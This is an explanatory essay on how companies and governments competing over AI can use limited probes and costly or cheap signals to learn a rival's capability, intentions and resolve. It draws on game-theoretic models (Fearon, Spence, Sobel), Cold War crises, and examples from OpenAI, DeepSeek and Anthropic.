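# Low-cost probes and signalling between rivals in AI

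## What AI rivals do not know about each other

Companies and governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes consider a major step, such as an early launch, a ban on chip sales or a slowdown, without knowing how their rivals would respond. One way to find out is a probe, a limited action taken at least partly to learn how a rival would respond to a larger one. Whether a probe can reveal anything depends on what the rival is hiding and what it gains by hiding it. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory for other subjects, mainly job markets and wars, and writers on AI have since borrowed it.

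### The two contests

One contest is among the frontier companies, which build the most capable models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes it as largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, counts only Anthropic and Google. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and, counting a private placement, raised $107 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion, and OpenAI's losses were far larger. Pejic argues that money buys better models and predicts that OpenAI will now struggle to raise it on good terms. However, OpenAI raised another $11 billion privately that same month, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* (2026). These companies are not purely rivals, since Google owns about 13.7% of Anthropic and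 so profits when Anthropic does well.

The other contest is between the United States and China. America has a few leading developers, while Gul counts dozens in China, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meituan, a food-delivery company. American models are ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months in late November. The two governments are also part of the contest. Washington has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), neither side trusts the other's motives or wants to slow down. However, the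 two governments agreed in late September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

Both contests are usually called races, and some writers think the word misleads. Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people may hurry even when it isn't in their own interest. Grace compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the prize first, when nobody knows whether a horse holds treasure or soldiers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* objects on different grounds, arguing that Chinese policymakers and companies care less about being first to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) than about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. Shortages of computing power and capital explain part of that focus, so it might shift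 if the shortages eased.

Grace's distinction does not help much in predicting a rival, since people who believe they are in a race will act as if they are in one. The Brookings point is more helpful, because an American planner who assumes that China wants what America wants may badly misjudge how China would respond to a launch or a pause.

### Capability, intention and resolve

A rival can hide its aims, its abilities, and how much it would risk to get its way. An observer can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

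The buildings and machines behind a rival's AI capability are the easiest part to check. Satellite pictures give a fair idea of how much data-centre capacity a country has. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that it is much harder to tell from a distance what algorithms run inside or what the resulting systems can do. Nor can a rival work out what those systems can do from computing power alone. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, by the figures in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026), yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did only six and a half months earlier.

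Estimates of China's distance behind the US in AI vary widely, even for published models. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month, but by mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. By late November Ahmed was writing of a nine-month gap. Some of this movement was real, because new American models had come out in between. But a planner who set policy on the July estimates would have assumed a much closer rival than one who waited until November. These figures also leave out models that developers have built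 but not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for them, though this is one analyst's personal estimate.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A couple of months can therefore matter a great deal. But Qian thinks measured capability does not drive the decision to slow down. Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones, and people in Washington still worry that China has a secret advantage the tests miss.

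Rivals may not know each other's intentions, meaning what each would do with its capabilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) formally studies competition between states over powerful AI, in which one state may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the other could no longer resist it. Both states know how bad it would be for the weaker one if the stronger used that lead to override its sovereignty, but only the stronger knows whether it would want to. Measuring its AI models would not reveal this. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its work on AI signalling that a company's motives may differ from those of its home government, so a foreign observer who understands one does not necessarily understand the other.

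Resolve is how much loss or risk an actor will accept to get its way. It is easy to confuse with strength. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the article behind much of this literature, contains a small model that helps to distinguish them. States A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a strip of territory. A would win a war with probability p. B's losses from fighting would be c, measured relative to how much B cares about the prize, so a low c means high resolve. War is therefore worth 1 − p − c to B. If A takes a share x without a war, B is left with 1 − x. B will accept this as long as 1 − x is at least 1 − p − c, which means as long as x is no more than p + c.

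Suppose that B is weak but determined, with p at 0.6 and c at 0.1. It gives way up to 0.7 and fights if A takes more. A stronger but more reluctant B, with p at 0.5 and c at 0.2, has the same limit. Even if A knew the limit, it could not tell which of these opponents it faced, and usually it does not know the limit either. Fearon shows that, under broad conditions, A's best choice is then to take enough to run some risk of war, provided its own costs of fighting are not too large. Companies can face the same problem. A lab that answers a rival's launch within a week may have had a strong model ready, or may have shipped a weaker one before finishing the safety tests.

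### Why the decision turns on the answer

Suppose two invented companies, again A and B, have models of about equal strength, and A is considering delaying its next model by three months for safety testing. If B delays too, A keeps its customers and both companies end up with safer products, which counts as a gain of 6 for A. If B doesn't delay, A loses customers and an untested model reaches the market anyway, which counts as a loss of 4. Releasing on schedule counts as zero for A. A should expect to gain from delaying only if the chance that B will delay is above 40%, because at 40% the expected gain (0.4 × 6) and the expected loss (0.6 × 4) are both 2.4.

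The answer depends on B, not just on A's own model or wishes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, identify this as one obstacle to any slowdown, since each company may expect a rival to press ahead if it stops. Other large steps also depend on what the rival can do. An early launch benefits A more if B has nothing ready to launch in response, and a ban on chip sales benefits A more if B cannot soon make its own chips or retaliate in another market.

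### Types and beliefs

Game theorists model this kind of ignorance by giving the rival a type, a label for the hidden characteristics that determine how it will act. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard model, in which one player knows its own type, which is its private information. The other player starts with a prior belief, a probability for each possible type, then sees what the first player does and responds. In the example, B is either a matcher, which would wait if A waited, or a presser, which would not. If A's prior belief is that B is a matcher with probability 25%, A goes ahead with its launch, because 25% is below 40%.

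Then B puts off a minor product of its own to finish some tests. A thinks that a matcher would do this 60% of the time and a presser 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed behaviour is from one type than from the other, is 60 to 20, or 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when there are two types:

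odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A began with odds of 1 to 3 that B is a matcher. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. That is above the 40% threshold, so A should now delay its model. Had B shipped the minor product on time, the ratio would have been 40 to 80, or one half. A's odds would have dropped to 1 to 6, about 14%, and A would have stuck to its original plan.

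A doctor would use the same arithmetic to interpret a blood test, but here the 60% and the 20% describe how each type of B chooses to behave, and B may choose with A's reaction in mind. Sobel's model therefore requires an equilibrium, a stable pattern in which neither player could do better by changing course alone and the observer's beliefs match what each type actually does.

In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently, so their actions reveal their type. Sobel's main example is Michael Spence's account of education. An employer cannot see how able a worker is but can see how long the worker studied. If able workers find studying easier, they may study for so long that others would not think it worth copying them, even for the higher wage. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the observer learns nothing. Many real cases fall between the two, as the 60% and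 20% do.

The pattern that would hold between A and B depends on how much a presser would lose from a small delay and how much it would gain by passing for a matcher. If it would lose little and could gain three months alone in the market, pressers will start to delay as well. Once they delay as often as matchers do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and A's belief stays at 25%, whatever it sees.

The theory has gaps that matter in practice. The same incentives can support both patterns. Sobel's version of the education story, for example, has another equilibrium in which every worker studies for the same time, because employers would take any other choice as a mark of low ability. Bayes' rule also gives no answer after an action that no type was expected to take, because the formula then becomes zero divided by zero. Finally, the model assumes that each player knows its own type. Qian asked people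 in Washington how large a lead over China would make a slowdown comfortable, and none had a clear answer. A rival trying to learn America's resolve on that point may therefore be looking for an answer that Americans have not agreed on.

### Why a rival's word does not settle it

Rivals could more simply ask each other what they want to know, and both might seem to have good reason to answer truthfully. Fearon gives the example of two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. But if each is privately certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake and save the cost of the fight by pooling what they know. Ignorance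 alone is therefore a poor explanation of why rivals blunder into conflicts, because it leaves open why they do not resolve it by talking.

Fearon's explanation is that each also wants a larger share of the bargain and can gain it by misrepresenting itself. A state may exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight to win concessions. It may also hide its strength so that the other side does not prepare a defence against it, or hide its willingness to fight so as not to look like the aggressor. AI developers have similar reasons to overstate or understate their progress. A company raising money would like to seem further ahead than it is, but it might prefer to seem further behind if it feared that its lead would provoke rivals or regulators.

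In the territorial model, Fearon lets B make any announcement without penalty before A moves. If A took less whenever B claimed to be ready to fight, every B would make that claim, however willing it was to fight, and A would have no reason to act on it. In any equilibrium where A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

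The two companies are in much the same position. Suppose B promises to wait if A does. A matcher would make that promise and mean it, but a presser would make it too, because it gains the most if A waits. Since both types are equally likely to make the promise, the likelihood ratio is 1 and A's estimate stays at 25%.

Fearon allows exceptions. An announcement that requires a sacrifice can convey information that one requiring no sacrifice cannot. Parties who deal with each other often enough, over similar enough matters, may also value a reputation for honesty more than one successful bluff. AI companies interact often, since they release models every few months. But if a step were large enough to decide the contest, they would have few later dealings in which a reputation for honesty could help them.

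## What a probe is and how it differs from a signal, a threat and a seizure

A may learn something from what B does, though it learns nothing from B's promise to wait. Suppose that A, still considering the three-month delay, delays a minor product by two weeks, says publicly that it wants more time for safety tests, and watches whether B delays anything of its own. If B instead uses the two weeks to pursue A's customers, A has lost a little business and has some idea of how B would respond to a longer delay.

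A's two-week delay is a probe because it meets three conditions. It is limited, so A gives up and risks far less than it would with the larger step it is considering, a three-month delay. A has not yet decided whether to take that larger step. A also wants to use B's response as evidence when it decides.

An act that fails any of these conditions is not a probe. If A stopped all its work for three months to see what B would do, it would be taking the large step itself. If A was not considering a longer delay, it would just be shipping a minor product late. If A delayed only because of a fault found in testing, it would not be probing, even if B's response was revealing. A was also not probing in the earlier example, where B chose on its own to delay a minor product and A drew conclusions from that.

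The definition allows for mixed motives, because few companies would delay anything only to see how a rival reacts. A may need the two weeks anyway and announce the delay publicly enough for B to notice. What counts as "limited" also depends on the company, since a two-week delay would be trivial for Google but could put a start-up out of business if it was about to run out of money.

### George and Smoke's three patterns

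The idea of a probe comes from the study of deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of acting outweigh the benefits. *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (George and Smoke, 1974) examined 11 Cold War cases in which deterrence failed and sorted the failures into three patterns, which *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy, 2008) summarises. In a fait accompli, the challenger thinks the defender's commitment is weak and takes what it wants. In what Levy calls "a limited, reversible probe", the commitment is ambiguous, and the challenger creates a controlled crisis to pressure the defender into clarifying where it stands. In controlled pressure, the challenger accepts that the commitment is firm but hopes to wear it down by exploiting local advantages.

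The patterns differ mainly in what the challenger believes about the defender, and only the prober is unsure. Likewise, if company A were certain that company B would not wait, A would have no reason to test B with a two-week delay.

Other parts of the typology fit AI less well. George and Smoke's prober challenges a defender and wants to pressure it, whereas A's delay is friendly and puts no pressure on B. The definition used here therefore includes the search for information but not the hostility. It also omits "reversible", because a small act can have lasting effects. One of Levy's two examples of a reversible probe is the Berlin Wall, which the East Germans began building in 1961 and which stood for 28 years. Perhaps "reversible" fits the first days, when the builders could still have stopped if Western troops had intervened.

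In nearly all of the 11 cases, deterrence failed gradually. As Levy explains, this gave defenders warning and time to strengthen their position, but it also gave challengers feedback they could use to refine their tactics.

Later writers made this feedback the main point. *Geopolitical Probing and American Power* (Noonan, 2013) quotes a 2011 article by the foreign-policy analysts Wes Mitchell and Jakub Grygiel, who compared probing to "hypothesis-testing". They argued that America's rivals were pushing at the edges of its commitments to see how much they could change with little effort or risk. Their later article, *Predators on the Frontier* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016), describes probing as a mixture of assertive diplomacy and "small but bold military actions". This description is narrower than the definition used here because it covers only challenges to a stronger power,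 but broader because it doesn't require the prober to have a particular larger step in mind.

### Signals, words and threats

A signal sends information from the actor to its audience, while a probe brings information back to the actor. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether A would still delay the minor product if it already knew how B would respond. It would if it wanted to show its customers that it was careful, but it would have no reason to if it only wanted to learn about B.

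B will still draw conclusions about A from the delay, perhaps that A is cautious or that its product is in trouble. So a probe that B can see is likely to work as a signal too, whether or not A wants it to. A delay that loses A sales may convince B more than a press release would.

Cheap talk can also serve as a probe. On 10 November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said in a speech that it was time for East Germany to take control of access to West Berlin, the part of the city that American, British and French troops held deep inside East Germany. Khrushchev gave up almost nothing by saying this. George and Smoke consider the possibility that the speech was meant to test the Western response. The Soviets would have learned more from a response such as a public vow to defend the city or a movement of troops than from a private assurance.

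Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that cheap talk can change what states believe about each other's intentions. In Trager's model, a threatened state can stand firm or back down, but it can also respond in other ways, such as looking for new allies, building up its arms or striking first. Such a reaction may harm the state that made the threat, so a state with little at stake has some reason not to make one, even though the words themselves do it no harm. This avoids Fearon's result, in which every B makes the same announcement because none of them loses by it.

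A coercive threat is meant to change what a rival does. Schelling insists in *The Art of Commitment* that it must leave the target a choice, so "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target believes that stopping will keep it safe. In one of his examples, French troops had occupied an Italian valley in 1945 against Allied plans. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. The French depended on those supplies, and the threat worked. Truman wanted the troops out and was not testing how de Gaulle would respond.

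Pressure can also spoil the evidence that a prober wants. Suppose A rents computing power to B and wants to know whether B would willingly delay its next model. If A threatened to cut off the computing power unless B delayed, and B then did so, A would learn that B needed the computers but not whether B would have delayed without the threat.

### Seizures and slices

A fait accompli need not involve any threat. *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson, 2016) gives the example of the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser, who nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. Someone who makes such a seizure wants to keep the gain and would prefer no response. If Nasser had been certain that nobody would resist, he would have had even more reason to go ahead, but a pure prober with the same certainty would have had no reason to act.

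Salami tactics are harder to separate from probes, because each step is small. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian Communist leader of the 1940s who boasted of cutting off rival parties like slices of salami. Maass gives the tactic four features:

- an enduring rivalry, in which each side counts the other's gains as its own losses
- faits accomplis, meaning deliberate changes to the existing situation without the other side's consent
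- limited scope, so that no single change should provoke major retaliation
- the prospect of doing it again.

A probe is also, by definition, limited in scope. A's two-week delay takes nothing from B, and A may never repeat it. Salami tactics between companies would be more like several developers promising to test every new model for 12 weeks, and then one testing for 11, then 10, then 9, and keeping the time it has gained.

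However, a slice can also provide information. Maass points out that even a failed fait accompli may give the state that tried it useful intelligence about its rival's interests and willingness to compete. Schelling describes the reverse, a probe that turns into a slice. A state stops a convoy or flies over a border, ready to call it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, it continues, expands the practice, and eventually treats it as a right.

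The target of a probe may therefore lose something by ignoring it. According to a study by Dan Altman that Maass cites, states have gained territory through seizures of this kind about nine times as often as through threats since the First World War. A government that knows this record has good reason to treat a small intrusion as the start of a seizure, even if the intruder only wanted information.

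### Screening and espionage

The closest concept to a probe in economics is screening, in which the party that lacks information designs a choice so that different types will choose differently. An insurer might offer drivers a cheap policy that leaves them to pay for small accidents and a more expensive one that covers everything. Careful drivers tend to take the cheap one. As with a probe, the insurer acts first and learns from the response. But selling policies is the insurer's business, and the insurer need not be planning any larger step. The insurer also fixes the options and must honour whichever one the driver picks. A can't limit B to two options, so B may respond to the two-week delay with something A never thought of, such as a lawsuit or a merger offer.

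A prober can use a form of screening by offering its rival a small deal. For example, company A could propose to company B that both delay a minor product by two weeks and let an outside auditor check that they did. If pressers dislike the audit more than matchers do, B's decision to accept or refuse is evidence about which type it is.

Espionage seeks facts directly, and the spy usually hopes that the target won't notice and so won't respond. A stolen file might show how strong B's next model is, or even what B plans to do if A delays, but it can't contain a decision that B hasn't made. Qian found that Washington had not decided how large a lead would be comfortable. A probe can sometimes make the rival decide such a question, which is close to what George and Smoke's prober does to a defender with an ambiguous commitment. The prober then learns an answer that didn't exist before it acted,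 and a different probe might have produced a different answer.

### One act with several purposes

On 27 November 1958, 17 days after Khrushchev's speech, the Soviet Union sent the Western powers a note demanding negotiations to make West Berlin a "free city" on terms that would put it largely under East German control. If there was no adequate agreement within six months, the Soviets would give East Germany control of the access routes to the city. This was a threat, with a demand, a deadline and a penalty. It was also part of a campaign of signals, since Khrushchev was trying to convince the West that new Soviet missiles had shifted the balance of power and that the Soviets cared more about Berlin than the West did.

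The Soviet note was arguably a probe as well. George and Smoke observe that the deadline was far enough away for the Soviets to see how the West was likely to respond before they had to act. The note was also vague enough to let them retreat, because another passage implied that negotiations only had to start within the six months. George and Smoke explain that in Soviet doctrine a risk that was not low was still acceptable if one could reduce it at will. Over the following months the Americans offered some minor concessions but would not give up their basic rights in the city, and the Soviets let the deadline pass.

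Jackson similarly describes North Korea's small attacks on the South both as a gradual form of fait accompli, meant to wear away confidence in the American alliance, and as "a recurring deliberate probe". Both descriptions can be true, because they refer to different aims North Korea may have had in the same attacks.

### Four company cases

Governments can probe with a single chip licence or a public complaint about distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The obvious candidates for company probes are more ordinary. Judging by the public evidence, several well-known ones are not probes.

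In April 2024 a model named "gpt2-chatbot", with no developer listed, appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It soon disappeared, and two similar models followed. In May OpenAI confirmed that one of them had been GPT-4o, which it was then launching. Like a probe, the test was limited and had a larger step planned after it. But it was a market test, because the evidence came from visitors' votes and OpenAI could use it without any response from its rivals. It would have been a probe only if OpenAI had also wanted to see whether rumours about the models would make a rival such as Google hurry.

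That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V2 model at a very low price. By the end of May, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had cut their prices too. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two models free. A price cut can be a good probe of how much money rivals are willing to lose, if a company tries it on one product before deciding whether to cut the rest. But DeepSeek set this price for everyone on its main new model, so there was no obvious larger cut left to test.

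OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, when only safety testers could apply to use it. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company would not release o3 separately, but in April it did. An announcement that a company can withdraw so easily is close to cheap talk, though it may still persuade customers to wait or discourage a rival from launching something similar. It would count as a probe only if OpenAI made it partly to find out what rivals would do before settling its own plans. The changes of plan don't establish that, because OpenAI could have had many other reasons for them.

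Release timing is the weakest candidate for a probe. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. This was a full launch, and the timing is easy to explain as a bid for attention. Google could not have built much overnight, so its presentations the next day were evidence of what it already had, and OpenAI could have seen those by waiting a day.

### Whether anyone can know the purpose

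These verdicts depend on what the companies wanted, which outsiders can rarely observe. A sceptic could therefore say that "probe" is only a label analysts apply afterwards. Noonan's article gives this view some support. When China declared a much larger air defence zone over the East China Sea in November 2013, Noonan suggested thinking of it as a geopolitical probe, but offered no evidence that Chinese leaders were waiting to learn anything from the response. An analyst who treats every unwelcome act as a probe will never find a counterexample, and may conclude that each one calls for a show of strength.

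Brodie was more confident. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a study for the RAND Corporation, he held that telling a probe from a determined aggression should not be difficult. That may be true when the difference is between a patrol and an army, but even a large attack can be hard to classify. Schelling thought the Korean War, which began when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, might have started as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the threshold for an American response.

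Sometimes evidence of a step's purpose is available at the time. Four days after Khrushchev's speech, with no public reaction yet from the West, Soviet personnel held three American army trucks outside Berlin for eight and a half hours. General Norstad, the Allied commander in Europe, apparently concluded that the Soviets were testing Allied reactions, and proposed sending a test convoy of his own. George and Smoke, writing 15 years later, found the same conclusion hard to avoid. They based it on the sequence of events, in which the Soviets made a demand, met with silence and then tried something slightly stronger. An outsider can look for the same pattern in a company by checking whether it waited after the small step and whether its next move depended on what the rival did.

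Where no such evidence exists, it is better not to call the act a probe, though the response to it may still be informative. A rival can respond only to what it sees, so two acts that look the same to it yield the same evidence, whatever the actor privately wanted. George and Smoke apply similar reasoning to Khrushchev's speech. They think a prompt American reply mattered whether Khrushchev planned the remark about Berlin or blurted it out in anger, because the Soviets would draw conclusions from silence. President Eisenhower stayed silent to avoid seeming "edgy", and apparently did not consider that the Soviets might take this for a lack of concern.

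DeepSeek's price cut shows the same thing in business. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek had priced the model according to its costs and had not expected such a reaction. He was particularly surprised that ByteDance matched the price on its flagship model, because he believed that large companies had much higher costs and would lose money by doing so. By his account, DeepSeek was not probing, but it gained evidence that either ByteDance was willing to bear losses to keep its customers or its costs were lower than Liang thought. Alibaba and Baidu could see ByteDance's price cut too, without having done anything to cause it.

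## How a cheap action can yield information

Signalling theorists usually hold that a suspicious audience will believe a claim only if making it is costly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written to explain that year's economics prize, credits Michael Spence with showing that people with private information may take costly actions to convey it credibly. In a probe, the rival is the party with something to hide, so the cost has to fall on the rival and not on the company probing. Company A could therefore learn something from a cheap action, such as delaying a minor product for two weeks, if the rival's response is costly to the rival.

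### Who has to pay

The education example in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) has two groups of workers. Each member of group I produces 1 for an employer, and each member of group II produces 2. Reaching education level y costs a group I worker y and a group II worker y/2, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

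A worker in either group gets 1 without studying. By meeting the education requirement y*, a group I worker gets 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1, and a group II worker gets 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So only group II workers will study if the requirement is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for example, studying would leave a group I worker with 0.5 and a group II worker with 1.25.

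Spence calls the difference in costs "a critical assumption". If studying cost both groups y, the requirement would have to be above 1 to keep group I out and below 1 to bring group II in, which is impossible. An employer would learn no more from a degree that cost everyone a fortune than from a free one. If studying cost the able workers in group II nothing, any requirement above 1 would still work, because it would deter imitators from group I.

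In Spence's job-market model, the employer does not have to study to learn a worker's type. A prober, A, is in the employer's position because it wants to learn the type of its rival, B. Spence's condition therefore applies to B's response, which must cost B more if it is one type than if it is the other. The condition sets no minimum on what A spends.

Suppose A is thinking of cutting the prices of all its models. A tough rival would match the cuts, and both companies would lose money, while a soft rival would let its customers go. As a probe, A cuts the price of one minor model for a month and watches whether its rival, B, matches. If B is tough, matching would cost it 2, because it has plenty of cash. If B is soft, matching would cost it 6, because it would have to borrow. Either type would save 4 if matching persuaded A to leave its other prices alone. So a tough B matches, a soft B doesn't,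 and A can tell which type it faces. If matching cost 2 and 3 instead, both types would match, and if it cost 5 and 6, neither would. In both cases A would learn nothing, however much it had lost on the minor model.

Even with costs of 2 and 6, separation isn't guaranteed. Neither type of B has a reason to match if A would leave its other prices alone without new evidence, and B knows that A won't take a failure to match as a sign of weakness.

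### Answers in words

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union wanted territory from Finland to help protect Leningrad, and its negotiators tried a probe that took almost no effort. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes them pointing to a map and repeatedly asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw at once what they were doing and refused to cooperate.

An answer might not have helped the Soviets much. Finland lost nothing by saying no, so it would have said no whether it was ready to fight or to give way. Stalin believed that the Finns would not dare to resist, so he kept to most of his demands, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war that followed.

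In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on the sender's report, when lying carries no penalty. In equilibrium the sender reveals only a range that contains the number. The reports can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

For example, suppose that A and B are planning a joint delay, and only B knows how many weeks of testing they need. Any figure from 0 to 10 is equally likely. A wants the delay to match the true figure, B wants it to be one week longer, and each dislikes a delay that is too long as much as one that is too short. If A believed exact figures, B would overstate them by a week, and A would stop believing them. But B can credibly report whether the figure is below or above three weeks. A would then choose the middle of the reported range, either 1.5 or 6.5 weeks.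 If the true figure is exactly three, B would like four weeks, which is equally far from both. B therefore prefers the shorter delay when the figure is below three and the longer one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If B wanted at least 2.5 extra weeks, however, nothing it said would help A.

Two companies that both fear a careless launch have more in common than Finland and the Soviet Union did, and if one asks the other a direct question, it may get a useful, though imprecise, answer.

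A small cost of lying does little to make a rival's messages more credible. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that as the cost of misreporting shrinks, his model comes arbitrarily close to one in which talk is free. If B answers a probe with a gesture that would cost any type of rival almost nothing, A should usually give it about as much weight as a public statement.

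### Answers that cost something

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can back up their words. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for instance to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by ensuring they will suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the second idea to Schelling's work in the 1950s. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing if the threat works, but they also run a greater risk of war, because retreat is harder.

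Later models allow more bluffing. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops sinks costs and also ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning. He showed that bluffing can then be worthwhile. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, found that bluffing also occurs when the penalty for backing down is too small. Weak defenders then make the same vows as strong ones. Challengers sometimes test a vow, and some of them meet a defender who fights.

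An AI company can also find the penalty for breaking a promise bearable. Anthropic pledged to pause the development of dangerous AI but later dropped the pledge. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A rival that had counted on the pledge would have overestimated how much it constrained Anthropic.

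Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the actor pays and in whether it pays regardless of what it does later. Combining these differences gives four possibilities. CSET applied all of them to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*:

- With sunk costs, the actor pays at the outset and can't recover the money. One AI example is a large investment in facilities for testing models.
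- With tied hands, the actor pays later, and only if it breaks its word, as when a company publicly commits itself to testing its models.
- With installment costs, the actor pays later, whether or not it keeps its word. An AI example is the continuing expense of accounting for how data centres use their chips.
- With reducible costs, the actor pays at the outset but recovers some of the cost if it does what it said it would. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can better understand.

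The same report treats Anthropic's early decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as an installment cost. Anthropic gave up possible revenue by waiting until another company had released a similar product.

Some of these examples fit loosely. CSET defines costly signals as those for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition covers tied hands but not sunk costs, which are already spent whether or not the sender backs down. And a company might build a testing facility simply to make better products. Under Spence's condition, the facility would be evidence of caution only if building it were less worthwhile for a careless company than for a careful one.

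Quek also tested how people judge such costs. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country, X, that threatened to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
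|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, low-cost threats were slightly less credible than free ones, though the differences could be chance. Only reducible costs made a threat more credible at the low level, perhaps because X could get its money back only by carrying out the threat. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read a free threat still found it credible.

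Those participants were members of the public reading about imaginary countries. However, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found in a survey experiment that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged resolve. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played a signalling game. Players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when they did. So a response may contain good evidence that the other side fails to use.

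Reducible costs may explain why some inexpensive actions have mattered in crises. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Such preparations cost little compared with a war but would make one less costly, so they are worth more to a government that expects to fight. Khrushchev received the report shortly before deciding to write a letter proposing a peaceful settlement. He had also just heard that American forces were on higher alert and that the United States was close to intervening in Cuba, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report contributed to his decision. In the price example, B might respond to A's probe by arranging a large line of credit, which would be cheap but much more useful to a company that meant to match A's prices than to one that didn't.

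An answer can be informative even when it costs every type almost nothing, if B has committed in advance to how it will act. Sawada and colleagues imagine a state that doesn't yet know how much it will care about a future dispute, and commits to one action if it turns out to be resolved and another if it doesn't. Because the commitment prevents an unresolved state from imitating a resolved one, the state can use the cheapest action that observers can recognise. If it is likely to be resolved, it saves money by reserving that action for the unlikely case in which it isn't, and doing nothing then signals resolve.

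Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such rules. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argues that automation could make it harder for states to read each other's intentions. The other side can interpret an automatic response correctly if it knows the rule, but otherwise it may mistake the response for a decision that somebody has just made.

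### What a probe is worth

Evidence about B is worth getting only if it could change what A does. Suppose that A would gain 8 by cutting all its prices if B is soft and lose 10 if B is tough, and that A thinks the two types equally likely. Cutting prices would then lose A 1 on average (half of 8 minus half of 10), while leaving them alone would gain or lose nothing. Without more evidence, A should therefore leave its prices alone. It should cut them only if the chance that B is tough is below 8/18, or about 44%.

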